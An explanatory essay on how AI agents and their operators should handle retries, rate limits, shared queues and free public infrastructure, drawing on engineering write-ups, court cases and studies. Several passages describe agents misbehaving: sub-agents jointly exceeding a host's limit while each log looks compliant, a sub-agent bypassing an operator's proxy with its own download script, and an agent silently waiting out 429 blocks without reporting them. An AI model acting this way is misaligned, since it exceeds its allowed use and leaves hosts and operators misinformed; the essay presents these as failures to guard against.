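Suppose a server that can handle 100 requests a second fails briefly, and 1,000 clients lose their requests at the same moment. If they all retry exactly one second later, the server can answer only 100 of them. With *exponential backoff*, which doubles the wait after each failure, the remaining clients still retry at the same time. The other 900 retry together two seconds later, and the 800 that fail again retry four seconds after that. The last 100 get through in the tenth round, 17 minutes after the server failed.

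*Jitter* adds a random element to the wait. If each client picks a random moment in the next 32 seconds, about 31 requests arrive each second, and they all have an answer in about half a minute.

*ContinuityBench* (2026) describes this problem in software that switches to a backup AI provider when the main one fails. The backup allowed 15 requests a minute, and 100 calls switched to it at once. The refused calls all retried at the same moment, every two seconds, so the provider's limit never reset. Exponential backoff with jitter solved the problem, and a later run of 750 requests finished without a dropped connection. Even with backoff, a provider with that limit needs more than six minutes to accept 100 calls.

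The random part of the wait has to be large. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheduler for coding agents that doubles the delay after each failure and adds a random amount no longer than the initial delay. With an initial delay of one second, 1,000 clients on their sixth wait would all return between 32 and 33 seconds later. Clients that reach the formula's maximum wait get no random delay. So little randomness does little harm when one scheduler manages a dozen agents, but a large number of separate clients should choose the whole wait at random. If a host sends everyone the same Retry-After time, an agent should wait that long plus a random amount.

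Scheduled jobs need jitter too. Amazon has found that many clients send their requests in the first seconds of a minute or just after midnight. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends giving each machine its own fixed offset for scheduled work, so that any overload follows a pattern engineers can recognise.

Backoff delays requests but may not reduce their number. *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) explains that backoff works well for a short spike, and for a limited number of clients that each finish one task before starting the next. It does almost nothing about a long overload caused by a million people who each visit once a day, because new arrivals do not know that others have backed off. The same problem applies to user-triggered fetchers if each question starts a new agent with no memory of earlier refusals.

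### How retries multiply

Retries can turn a slight overload into a serious one. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and these are retried a second later on top of the next 10,100, so it rejects 200, then 300. If a service's servers start to crash, a small reduction in traffic will not help. When only a tenth of them are working, traffic to a service that normally handles 10,000 requests a second may have to fall to about 1,000 before the rest can recover.

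When several layers of software each retry, the number of attempts multiplies. Google describes a system in which three layers each try four times, so one user action can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on an already overloaded database. An agent can easily have three such layers. Its HTTP library may try a request four times before reporting a failure, the tool may call the library four times, and the model may call the tool four times. If a supervising agent also runs the whole task up to four times, the total can reach 256.

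Amazon usually retries at only one layer. In an agent, this should normally be the HTTP library or the tool, because the model can't see how many attempts the layers below it have made. The error that reaches the model should include the number of attempts and the earliest time the model may try again. A model may also respond to a failure by trying a slightly different address or search term, and these requests should count against the same limit.

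A token bucket can also limit retries across many requests. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker (2022) describes a version in which each retry uses one token and each success adds a tenth of a token. When failures are rare, the client can retry nearly all of them. In a complete outage, it gains no tokens, so it stops retrying once the bucket is empty. Without this limit, retrying every request three times would quadruple the load on the failed server. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a similar quota in the standard settings of the software that developers use to call Amazon's cloud services.

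### What to do after each kind of failure

| What happened | Should the agent retry? | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The connection dropped, or a page took too long to load | Yes, once or twice | Wait briefly, with jitter |
| 429 | Yes, after any wait the host asks for | Slow every agent that shares the limit |
| 502, 503 or 504 | Yes, a few times | Double the wait each time, with jitter |
| 400 or 404 | No | Correct the request or report that the page is missing |
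| 403 or a demand to prove it is human | No | Treat it as a refusal and tell the user |
| An order, booking or payment timed out | Not yet | Find out whether the first attempt succeeded |

The last case, a timeout, is the most dangerous for users. The restaurant may have recorded the booking before the connection failed, so an agent that tries again could book two tables. Amazon advises that a request with side effects is safe to repeat only if the service is *idempotent*, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. Some services recognise repeats by a unique code that the client attaches to each order. Without such a code, the agent should look for a confirmation email or check the user's account before retrying.

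Timeouts that are too short cause needless retries, as they did in 1986. If an agent gives up on a search after five seconds and retries when the server needs eight, the server may do the search twice. Amazon often sets the timeout for calls between its own servers so that only about one normal request in 1,000 would exceed it, and allows extra time for calls over the internet. Jacobson's timer waits for the average response time plus twice the average deviation from it. If responses take 2 seconds on average and differ from that by an average of 1 second, the timer waits 4 seconds.

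The agent should give up when it has used all its attempts or when the answer would come too late to be useful. Google recommends setting one deadline at the start and passing the remaining time down to each later step. If a user can wait 30 seconds and the agent has spent 7 of them planning, a sub-agent should get no more than 23. When the user cancels, every request made on their behalf should stop.

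If a host specifies a ten-minute wait and the user needs an answer within one minute, the agent should tell the user immediately. It should explain what it has found, what is missing, why it stopped and when it could try again. In the library example, it could give the user the 41 titles it has checked and offer to check the other 19 in ten minutes, but it should not present the 41 as the whole list.

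### Needing fewer requests

Suppose an agent watches 200 product pages for price changes. Checking them every ten minutes takes 28,800 requests a day, and checking every hour takes 4,800. If the shop changes its prices once a day, checking each morning takes only 200 requests and is nearly as useful to the user. An operator should therefore work out how fresh the data has to be before setting a request rate.

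One shared check can serve every user who follows the same products, as with the shared library results. Asking the server to send a page only if it has changed saves less, because each check is still a request. If each page is 500 kilobytes and 5% of checks find a change, the 4,800 hourly checks made each day transfer about 120 megabytes instead of 2.4 gigabytes. But the server may have to query its database to find out whether a page has changed, so this saves bandwidth more reliably than computing time.

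Bulk access reduces the number of requests. An API that returns 100 records at a time can deliver 5,000 records in 50 calls. Some hosts also publish their whole collection as a file, which an operator can download once and search on its own machines. Downloading the whole file is wasteful if the user needs only three records.

Jobs that can wait should run when the host's visitors are asleep, which may be daytime for the agent's operator. They also need to start at different times. If 10,000 agents all begin at 2 a.m., the host gets a spike when nobody may be there to deal with it. If their start times are spread evenly over four hours, only about 0.7 agents start each second.

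### One budget for the whole fleet

A limit written into each agent does not cap the fleet's total rate, as the opening example of 10,000 agents shows. Backing off has the same problem if each agent does it alone. If 100 agents each send one request a second and the host refuses a request from one of them, that agent halves its rate and the total falls only from 100 requests a second to 99.5. The other 99 agents need to learn of the refusal so that they slow down too.

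Additive increase and multiplicative decrease also give equal shares to *clients*, however many of them belong to one operator. If nine agents from one company and one independent visitor all follow the rule on a server that handles 100 requests a second, the company gets about 90 and the visitor about 10. Floyd describes how early web browsers similarly opened several connections to a site to get more than one share. In response, the web's standard set a recommended limit of two connections per server for each single-user client. Floyd also describes an early design for a *congestion manager*, which makes all of a sender's connections to one destination act as one. She treats the choice of which unit should get a fair share as partly a matter of policy. A company with 1,000 users can reasonably argue for more than one person's share, but it should settle that with the host instead of taking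 the larger share by default.

The operator should set one request limit for each host and count every agent's requests against it. The SEC allows ten requests a second, so the operator might set its own limit at eight to leave a margin. With 400 agents, each could then send one request every 50 seconds on average. The limit should cover all the addresses that lead to the same servers, since a shop's main site and its search page may share a database.

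A shared limiter also has to choose which agent's request goes next. Suppose the budget is one request a second, one agent needs 200 pages, and nine others need two pages each. If the large job arrives first and the limiter serves requests in order, the other nine wait more than three minutes. If the agents take turns, all nine finish within 20 seconds, and the large job finishes after 218 seconds, the same as if it had gone last. The scheduler in *HiveMind* puts urgent tasks first and orders equally urgent ones by estimated resource use, lowest first.

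Agents often run in several data centres, and checking every request with a central limiter can be slow. The operator can instead lend each centre part of the request budget for a short time, for example two requests a second to each of four centres, and move unused shares to centres that need more. If a centre loses contact with the limiter, something has gone wrong, so it should fall back to a low fixed rate rather than continue without a limit.

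Sharing information also improves decisions about retries. Brooker simulated the same total number of requests coming from 10, 100 and 1,000 clients, each keeping its own count of failures. With many small clients, token buckets hardly limited retries, because each client started with a full bucket and made too few requests to empty it. *Circuit breakers*, which stop retries when failures pass a threshold, stopped them too early. A limiter that handles all the requests can estimate the failure rate much more accurately. The limiter in *HiveMind* stops all traffic for ten seconds when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, then sends a single request to test whether the service has recovered.

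Agyemang and colleagues built their scheduler after running 11 Claude Code agents at once on a single Anthropic API key. Three of them failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each, although the service had enough capacity to serve all 11 one after another. In tests on a simulated API with 10 or more agents, 72% to 100% of uncoordinated agents failed, compared with 0% to 18% of those that used the scheduler. Much of the improvement probably came simply from retrying failed requests, since the simulated agents stopped at the first error they could not recover from. In a test with 11 agents, nine failed when the scheduler limited only the number of simultaneous requests, and eight failed without a scheduler. The study measured whether the agents finished their work, but not how the service performed for other users.

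Sub-agents can together exceed a request limit without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent told to send one request a second splits its task among ten sub-agents and gives each the same instruction. If they all obey it, the host gets ten requests a second. If each sub-agent starts five more and they all work at once, the host gets 60 requests a second. Each agent's log still shows it keeping to its limit. A parent agent therefore has to divide its limit among its sub-agents instead of giving each one the full amount.

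It is safer not to depend on the model for this. *HiveMind* runs as a proxy, a program that all outgoing requests pass through, so it covers sub-agents without any change to their code. An operator using a proxy must also block other routes to the internet, or a sub-agent could bypass the proxy by writing and running its own download script. Adding up the requests in the proxy's log by host gives the operator the same total that each host receives.

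## Taking turns for tickets, bookings, reviewers' time and market orders

An operator can make its own agents take turns, but its agents also compete with strangers. The usual rule among strangers is first come, first served. This works at a shop counter because a person has to be there, can stand in only one line at a time, and gives up time they could spend on something else. People who don't much want what is on offer stay away, so waiting limits demand somewhat like the toll in Naor's queue.

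Suppose a venue puts 100 tickets on sale online at 10 a.m. and 1,000 people want one. A person might need 20 seconds to choose a seat and pay, while an agent might need one second. If 100 of the buyers use agents, the tickets are gone before anyone else reaches the payment page. If all 1,000 use agents, the tickets go to the buyers whose requests arrive a few milliseconds earlier, regardless of how much they want to go. An agent also loses nothing by waiting, so it can wait in 1,000 lines at once or hold 1,000 places in the same line.

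### How people defend a line

The psychologist Stanley Milgram and three colleagues published an experiment on queue-jumping in 1986. PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* (2008) describes how their assistants went to 129 lines at betting shops, railway stations and other places in New York. Each assistant stepped between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here", and faced forward. The assistant left after a minute, or earlier if somebody objected.

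Somebody reacted in about half of the lines, if only with a dirty look, and physically removed the intruder in 10%. The rate of objections rose to 91% when two people pushed in together. In some lines, the researchers also placed accomplices who stood just behind the intruder and did nothing. The rate fell to 5% when two of them stood between the intruder and the next real customer.

An intruder delays everyone behind them by the same amount, so the delay alone can't explain why distance matters so much. Psychology in Action's *Milgram's Other Work* suggests that people look to others to decide how to behave, and that the accomplices' silence made the intrusion seem acceptable. Milgram also thought people put up with some queue-jumping because a challenger may lose their own place and a fight would hold everyone up.

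People also care about the order for its own sake. In *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) described various kinds of queue-jumping to fans waiting overnight for places near the stage. Jarrett (2008) reports in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* that the fans were as upset by someone who pushed in behind them, without affecting their place, as by someone who pushed in ahead.

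An agent in an online sale faces none of these reactions, because other customers can't see it join or tell it from a person. They learn only that the wait is long, like Milgram's customers behind the silent accomplices. Only the host sees the whole line, so the host and the operators of the agents in it are responsible for keeping order.

### Ticket limits and the BOTS Act

The US *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (BOTS Act) turned part of this etiquette into law. It bans bypassing the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce their posted purchase limits or rules about the order of buying. It also bans people from reselling tickets obtained this way if they took part in the bypassing or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, and the National Law Review puts the maximum fine at $53,088 per violation.

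This law does not forbid software from buying two tickets through the ordinary checkout, although the ticket seller's terms may. An agent that bypasses a virtual waiting room probably breaks the law.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had enforced the Act only once before a presidential order in 2025. In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland. It alleged that the firm had bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year, using thousands of accounts and credit card numbers, disguised network addresses, and devices that receive verification codes for many phone numbers at once. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets, the firm allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets, an average of 5.6 per account, so checking each account separately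 might have found nothing wrong.

The firm replied that the Act did not apply because the firm did not use bots. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Maryland rejected this argument and refused to dismiss the case. The Act applies to "any person", and its operative text never mentions bots. The court added that the Act applies regardless of how strictly a ticket seller enforces its own policies. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

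The FTC settled a similar case with Elite Events, a Georgia broker. The agency accused Elite of using 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert that also had a six-ticket limit. Elite allegedly hired hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to do much of its buying. The proposed penalty is over $10.7 million, but Elite will pay only $300,000 because it can't afford the rest. The case shows that a buyer with enough workers can evade a limit without clever software, and AI agents make that labor much cheaper.

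Later cases are larger or test the law's scope. The Justice Department has accused the broker Reps and Company of buying more than 18 million tickets and making $120 million by reselling them, according to WSOC TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026). The FTC has also sued Ticketmaster and its parent Live Nation, partly under the BOTS Act. The company responds that the agency is punishing Ticketmaster for abuse by scalpers, according to Houghton's *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* (2026). The courts may therefore have to decide whether the Act also applies to a host that fails to enforce the rules of its own queue.

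### Holding a place that nobody may use

Reservations are easy to hoard because most restaurants don't charge for them. New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, in force since February 2025, bars third-party services from listing or selling a restaurant's reservations without its written agreement. Because the law is aimed at resale, it does little to stop an agent from booking several tables for one dinner and selling none of them.

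Suppose 100 people each ask an agent for a table on Friday, and each agent books three tables and cancels two that afternoon. That frees 200 tables too late for most people to use. Each user gains a little flexibility, but other diners see "fully booked" all week, and restaurants lose business when they can't refill the tables. Many restaurants would respond by requiring a deposit from everyone.

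An agent may also hold places without meaning to. In *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues checked whether online shops publish enough information for an agent to decide on a purchase. Only 18 of 330 merchants published enough to work out the full price. An agent that needs the total may therefore start a checkout to see it, and on many ticket and travel sites this takes the seat or room off sale for several minutes. An agent that compares ten offers this way blocks ten places when it needs only one. The browser agent in the study's tests was not allowed to place holds, use carts or make payments.

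That rule suits any agent that is only comparing options. Once the user has decided, the agent can hold one place, check the terms, and then either buy it or release it immediately. If it also needs to hold a backup, it should ask the user how long the backup is worth keeping and cancel it once the first choice is confirmed.

### A reviewer's turn

Open-source software projects depend on volunteers who read bug reports and proposed code changes. Every report joins the queue for their time, because a reviewer has to read it to judge whether it is useful.

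Before language models, reviewers' queues stayed short because a plausible report took work to write. Suppose a project pays $500 for each real security flaw, and a volunteer needs an hour to check each report. Someone who needs ten hours to write a report will send only those that are likely to be right. An agent that writes reports for $1 each breaks even when one in 500 is right, and at that rate volunteers spend 500 hours checking reports for each real flaw.

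The best-known case is curl, a program for transferring data that is built into a vast number of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026, after it had paid out more than $100,000 since 2019. Stenberg wrote that more than 15% of reports had once described real vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025 as AI-written reports arrived. If each report takes an hour to review, reviewers went from spending less than 7 hours per real vulnerability to more than 20.

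The project still had a heavy load of reports after it stopped paying for them. By the spring of 2026, Stenberg was describing far fewer worthless reports but very many competent ones, some of them very good, which took hours of each day. These reports are worth sending because they tell the project about real flaws, but 30 correct reports of minor bugs can delay the review of one that describes a dangerous flaw. An operator whose agents find many flaws in one project should therefore report the most serious first and ask the maintainers how many reports they can handle in a week.

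Code contributions cause the same problem, and a change can take longer to review than to write. Some projects also set easy tasks aside for newcomers to learn on. An agent that completes one in a minute takes up reviewers' time and leaves one fewer task for newcomers.

### Market orders

Exchanges have dealt with fast automated participants for longer than most hosts have. A typical exchange handles orders one at a time as they arrive, so the fastest trader goes first. Sending and cancelling an order costs almost nothing. In *quote stuffing*, a trader sends and cancels huge numbers of orders within moments, which can slow down rivals whose computers have to process every message. The finance researchers Jared Egginton, Bonnie Van Ness and Robert Van Ness found such bursts in over 74% of US-listed shares during 2010. Shares cost more to trade during the bursts. The researchers' method detects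 intense activity but can't show why a trader sent the messages.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. The official report by the two US market regulators attributed the fall mainly to a program that a fund company was using to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, though some analysts blamed quote stuffing. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. As buyers became scarce, high-speed traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours. A five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall.

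Unlike backoff, the selling program's rule made it sell faster as stress in the market grew, because the signal it followed rose with that stress. An agent can make the same mistake on a website if it treats heavy activity as a reason to hurry, for example by checking more often as an event sells out.

Since 2018, European Union rules have required exchanges to limit each member's ratio of unexecuted orders to trades. The exchange divides the number of orders by the number of trades and subtracts one, so a member that sends 1,000 orders and makes 10 trades has a ratio of 99. Airlines watch a similar figure, the number of searches for each booking. Ratios like these discourage requests that don't end in a trade or booking, but they can also penalise useful activity, such as updating a price when news arrives. A client can also lower its ratio by making tiny trades it doesn't need.

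The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that the underlying fault is that exchanges handle orders one at a time. Suppose ten equally fast firms trade a share, and one has offered to sell it at $10. News then makes the share worth $10.05. The seller tries to cancel its offer while the other nine try to buy. The first message to arrive wins, so the seller is too late nine times in ten, even though all ten firms saw the public news at the same moment. Firms post worse prices to cover such losses, so ordinary investors bear the cost.

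Faster equipment did not remove these races. The economists compared a Chicago futures contract with a New York fund that tracks the same share index. The median duration of gaps between the two prices fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each gap stayed roughly the same, but each firm had to spend more to keep up.

They propose collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trading them all at one price in an auction. A trader who is 0.1 milliseconds faster than rivals then benefits from that speed only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval, which happens one time in 1,000. Otherwise, all the traders' orders arrive in the same batch, and the traders have to compete on price.

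### Fair turns on a model server

Agents also wait for the computers that run their own models. Serving requests in order of arrival can be unfair, because one task may need hundreds of requests and wait again for each one. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines fairness for the whole task. It starts with *slowdown*, the time a task takes on a shared server, including waiting, divided by the time it would take with the server to itself.

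A task may be slow only because the server is busy. Its *normalised slowdown* accounts for this by comparing it with an ideal system that divides the workers (the processors that run the model) equally among active *root agents*. A root agent is the one that started a task, and its sub-agents split its share. The normalised slowdown is the amount of service the task was entitled to under this system, divided by the work it got done. A value of 1 means the task received its fair share, and a higher value means it fell behind.

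For example, with four workers and eight root agents, each task is entitled to half a worker. A task that would take 10 minutes with a worker to itself should therefore take 20. If it takes 60, it was entitled to 30 minutes of worker time and got 10, so its normalised slowdown is 3. If the task starts sub-agents and five of its agents are waiting for the model at once, each is entitled to a tenth of a worker, so the task gains nothing from the extra agents.

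Lee and colleagues built Duru, a system that puts the tasks furthest behind their fair share first and admits a waiting task that has fallen behind even when the server's memory budget is full. They tested it by replaying recorded sessions, mostly from coding agents, in 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware. Compared with an existing scheduler, Duru cut the 99th-percentile normalised slowdown, the level that only the worst-treated 1% of tasks exceed, by an average of 44.4%. Servers completed between 91.8% and 127.4% as much work as with the existing scheduler. Fairness got worse in one combination because long prompts slowed the other tasks running beside them, which reordering the queue can't prevent.

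The study also shows that keeping an agent's data in memory between requests, so that the server doesn't have to process the same text again, can help the typical user but hurt unlucky ones. In one test, it cut the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7, because agents already in memory kept new ones out.

Under this definition, a task doesn't get a larger share by creating sub-agents. But a user who splits one job among five separately started root agents still gets five shares. To prevent this, a host would have to group root agents by the account or company behind them.

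### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Who gets a place | Main cost | What extra identities gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Every entrant has an equal chance | Some places go to people who want them less | One more chance each |
| Cap per person | More people, with fewer places each | Large families and groups may need more | One more allowance each |
| Deposit | People who can spare the money | Money tied up until the visit | Little, since each needs its own deposit |
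| Batching | Depends on how the host chooses within a batch | Everyone waits for the batch to close | Nothing in speed, but perhaps in the choice that follows |
| Priority by need | People with the strongest claim | Someone has to check the claims | Less than a false claim does |

Lotteries and caps both fail if one person can easily use many names. Suppose 1,000 people enter a draw for 100 tickets, so each has a 10% chance. If one of them enters under 100 names, that person can expect about nine tickets, and everyone else's chance falls to 9.1%. A deposit of $20 per entry would require that person to put up $2,000, but it would not deter a reseller who expects to use or sell every ticket. Deposits work better against people who book tables or appointments and don't show up.

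People widely support priority by need when they can see the need. *Cutting in Lines* (2016) mentions travellers who ask to go ahead because they are about to miss a flight, and a paediatrician in Haifa whose sign asked patients to let urgent cases through. It also says that people firmly reject queue-jumping in lines for a limited-time show or rationed goods. In emergency rooms, someone with a cut hand usually accepts waiting behind someone with a broken leg, according to Pursuit's *Now we know*. In all these lines, a liar has to face the people they overtake. An agent can easily write a moving account of its user's urgency and send it to every host, so priority by need online requires evidence the host can check, such as a departure time on a ticket.

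Governments can also remove the motive to cheat by banning resale for profit. *UK Fast-Tracks Ticket Scalping Ban; Will US Follow?* (Houghton, 2026) reports that reselling concert tickets for profit will soon be illegal in the UK. *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026) estimates that professional resellers and ticket platforms' service charges together add over $11 billion a year to what US audiences pay. A resale ban would remove the reason to buy 273 tickets to one concert, but it would not help when 10,000 people each send an agent to buy a ticket for their own use.

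For a popular sale, a host would probably do best to combine several of these remedies. It could take entries for a whole day, allow one per verified person, draw the winners at random and put their names on the tickets. Entering faster would then give no advantage, and extra identities would be hard to get. However, buyers would have to prove who they are, which means giving up some privacy and shuts out people without the right documents.

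### What an agent should do when the host has no remedy

Many hosts have no limits or waiting rooms. Suppose a town pool releases 20 places in a children's swimming class at 8 a.m. on a plain web form, and a parent asks an agent to get one. The agent should submit the form once, for one child, under the parent's real name. It should not open a second session in case the first is slow, or reload the page every second from 7 a.m., since the opening time is public. If the class is full, it can join the waiting list and tell the parent.

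The operator has the harder decision. If 30 parents use the same product, its agents can take all 20 places in the first second, before any other parent has typed a name. The operator could have each agent submit at a random moment within the two minutes or so that a person needs to fill in the form. Some of its users will then lose places they could have had, so it should tell them beforehand. That loss seems fair for a public service meant for all residents. In a commercial ticket sale full of resellers' bots, the same delay would mostly give tickets to the resellers, so it is easier to defend letting agents submit once per user immediately.

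The operator also should not let its users pay more to go first in a public line, because it would be selling something that belongs to the host. When its users want more places than it can get, it can choose among them by lottery.

Before reporting a bug to reviewers, an agent should reproduce it and search for earlier reports of it. The report should say that an AI system wrote it, and a person who understands the report should be ready to answer questions. The operator should set one limit per project on the total number of reports its agents send. An agent whose report is still waiting for review should not send another to the same volunteer unless the new flaw is urgent.

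An agent that places market orders should send only those it is willing to see filled. It should limit the price and total size of its orders as well as how fast it sends them, and it should stop and ask its user when prices move beyond what the user's instructions cover.

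## Using free infrastructure that others pay for

Coding agents mostly rely on services that, unlike tickets and shares, have no price. They download free software libraries, look things up on Wikipedia and store their work on GitHub, while donors, foundations and a few companies pay for the servers. Until recently these hosts also set few limits, so they depended heavily on users to restrain themselves.

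An operator might run 1,000 coding tasks a day, each on a fresh virtual machine that installs the same 100 libraries. Its agents would make 100,000 downloads a day. If the operator kept its own copies, it would download each library once and then fetch only new versions. It pays no fee either way, and downloading everything again for each task is wasteful but needs no setup.

### Package registries

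A *package registry* is a public store of software libraries, such as Maven Central for Java, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a developer or an agent builds a program, a tool automatically downloads the libraries the program needs, often hundreds of them.

In September 2025 the organisations behind several registries published *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025), a joint statement about who pays for them. According to the statement, a small number of organisations bear most of the cost, and most large commercial users contribute nothing. Companies' build systems and security scanners often run without caching or throttling, and AI agents were adding to the waste. The signatories wanted to keep access open and proposed funding in proportion to use, paid tiers for high volumes, and paid extras such as usage statistics.

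The registries expect to serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, or over a billion an hour, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026). *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026) gives the same figure for 2025, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. Serving these downloads costs millions of dollars a year. If the bill were $10 million, a million downloads would cost a dollar, which helps explain why developers see little reason to avoid a single install. Publishing is also growing, from about 360 new packages a day on PyPI in 2025 to nearly 900 a day in 2026, and registry staff have to deal with malicious ones.

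PyPI depends heavily on caching. According to its own figures, Fastly, a delivery network that donates its service, answers just under 99% of requests from stored copies, so only about one in 70 reaches the servers that PyPI rents from Amazon. If that became one in 35, the load on those servers would double, although Fastly would still be answering 97% of requests. The Python Software Foundation's *How AWS Powers PyPI and the PSF* (2026) reports that spending on Amazon's services was 69% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier. Spending had previously grown 25% in eight years. The foundation mentions agents that install packages, people writing more Python, and more automated builds, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Donated credits cover nearly all of the bill, and one person works full time on the infrastructure.

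A small part of the internet creates most of this demand. Brian Fox of Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, found that under 1% of network addresses account for 82% of the repository's use, and that the three largest cloud companies send 80% of its traffic. An earlier Sonatype analysis, *Maven Central and the Tragedy of the Commons*, traced many of the addresses with the heaviest use to some of the world's largest companies. These figures count addresses rather than users. Many customers can share one cloud address, and one customer can use thousands of addresses for a few minutes each. Even so, fixing a few large systems would probably reduce demand more than asking every developer to be careful. Sonatype's *Free Isn't Free* attributes the waste to tools' default settings and design decisions, not bad intent.

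### New limits at Maven Central and Open VSX

Sonatype first slowed down individual IP addresses that were using Maven Central. Its *Beyond IPs* describes how it then found whole organisations flooding the registry, and it now looks at the combined traffic of an organisation, platform or shared connection. According to *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*, the download limits affect only the top few percent of traffic patterns so far, and Sonatype will lower the thresholds. A client over the threshold gets a 429 error and a short block. If the pattern continues, the blocks grow longer, up to 30 days. Sonatype may skip these steps and permanently block a client that tries to evade the limits.

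Many organisations ignored the short blocks and contacted Sonatype only when longer ones disrupted their work. An agent can delay its operator's response in the same way if it waits out each 429 and finishes its task without reporting them. The operator also needs to check more than the build that failed, because another job on the same network may have caused the block.

Maven Central has separate limits for publishing. Sonatype's *Maven Central Publishing Limits* reports that in a 90-day period, a tenth of *namespaces*, the names under which publishers release software, accounted for more than 88% of new files. About the top 10% of publishers reach the limits, which were recently 1,167 files, 78 megabytes or seven releases a month. A publisher that exceeds a limit has 30 days to cut back or ask for an exemption, after which Sonatype refuses further releases over that limit. Since October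 1, 2026, companies have also needed a paid subscription to publish anything that supports a commercial product, at any volume.

In *Scaling the Open VSX Registry responsibly with rate limiting*, the Eclipse Foundation estimates that one developer directing dozens of agents can create as much load as twenty or more ordinary users on Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors such as Cursor and Google Antigravity. The foundation presents no measurements for this estimate, so other hosts should check their own logs before planning around it. Hosts also have to decide whether to set limits per developer or per agent. If twenty agents share one person's allowance, they use it up in a twentieth of the time, but if each agent gets its own, one developer can put as much load on the registry as twenty people.

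The foundation's answer is to replace one limit for everyone with tiers for different kinds of use. Ordinary developers should notice little change. Anonymous high-volume clients face a baseline limit, and organisations that need sustained heavy access arrange it with the registry. The foundation planned to observe traffic before adjusting any limits, and to discuss the changes in public.

### Why rarely read pages cost Wikimedia more

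The number of requests is a poor guide to what they cost the host. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has two main data centres and five caching centres that keep copies of pages closer to readers. If 10,000 people read one popular article that nobody is editing, the main data centres may have to supply it only once. But nearly all of a crawler's requests go to the main data centres if it reads 10,000 articles that nobody else has opened lately. A limit on requests per second would treat both sets of requests alike.

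Petrillo and Müller reported in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* (2025) that bots made 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both figures covered the same requests, a bot's page view would be about 3.4 times as likely to be expensive as a person's, but this is only a rough guide because the 65% also includes bots that use other access points, such as APIs. Bandwidth use had risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that much of the demand was for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. Crawlers also visited the Wikimedia Foundation's bug tracker and code review site.

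Wikimedia introduced limits across all its APIs in March 2026. About a third of API requests then came from clients that did not identify themselves, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). Anonymous clients now get a low limit, and the foundation planned higher ones for identified clients from April. It had previously advised bots not to log in, because anonymous requests are easier to answer from a cache. It now asks them to log in, which suggests that it will accept some loss of caching to know who sends the traffic.

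A service can also set different limits for different requests, since some cost more to serve than others. Crossref, which keeps records of scholarly publications, did this in July 2026. Its *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) explains that the change mainly affects a few users who send large volumes of complex requests from several addresses.

### GitHub's outage of August 17, 2026

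GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts public projects for free and charges many companies for private work. On August 17, 2026, much of it failed for more than seven and a half hours. GitHub (2026) attributes the failure to a new peak in traffic and a component that did not scale up. The component was a *sidecar*, a helper program that handles a service's network connections. When the sidecar reached its limit, requests backed up and overloaded the machines that distribute traffic in one data centre. This disrupted the login checks that many other GitHub services depend on.

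A bug in a client program then slowed the recovery by repeating failed requests. GitHub's first write-up, quoted in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026), identifies the program as the code editor VS Code. One login service normally received 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second, and the bug helped push that to between 70,000 and 100,000. GitHub's engineers had to block these requests and let them back in gradually. A cap on retries in the editor could have prevented most of that extra load, whatever caused the original peak.

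In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (Fedorov, 2026), GitHub calls the outage a capacity failure and notes that monthly commits (saved changes to code) had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. It does not say that agents caused the peak. But Bishop (2026), reporting on the day of the outage in *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform*, wrote that the use of AI coding tools had grown faster than GitHub had planned for.

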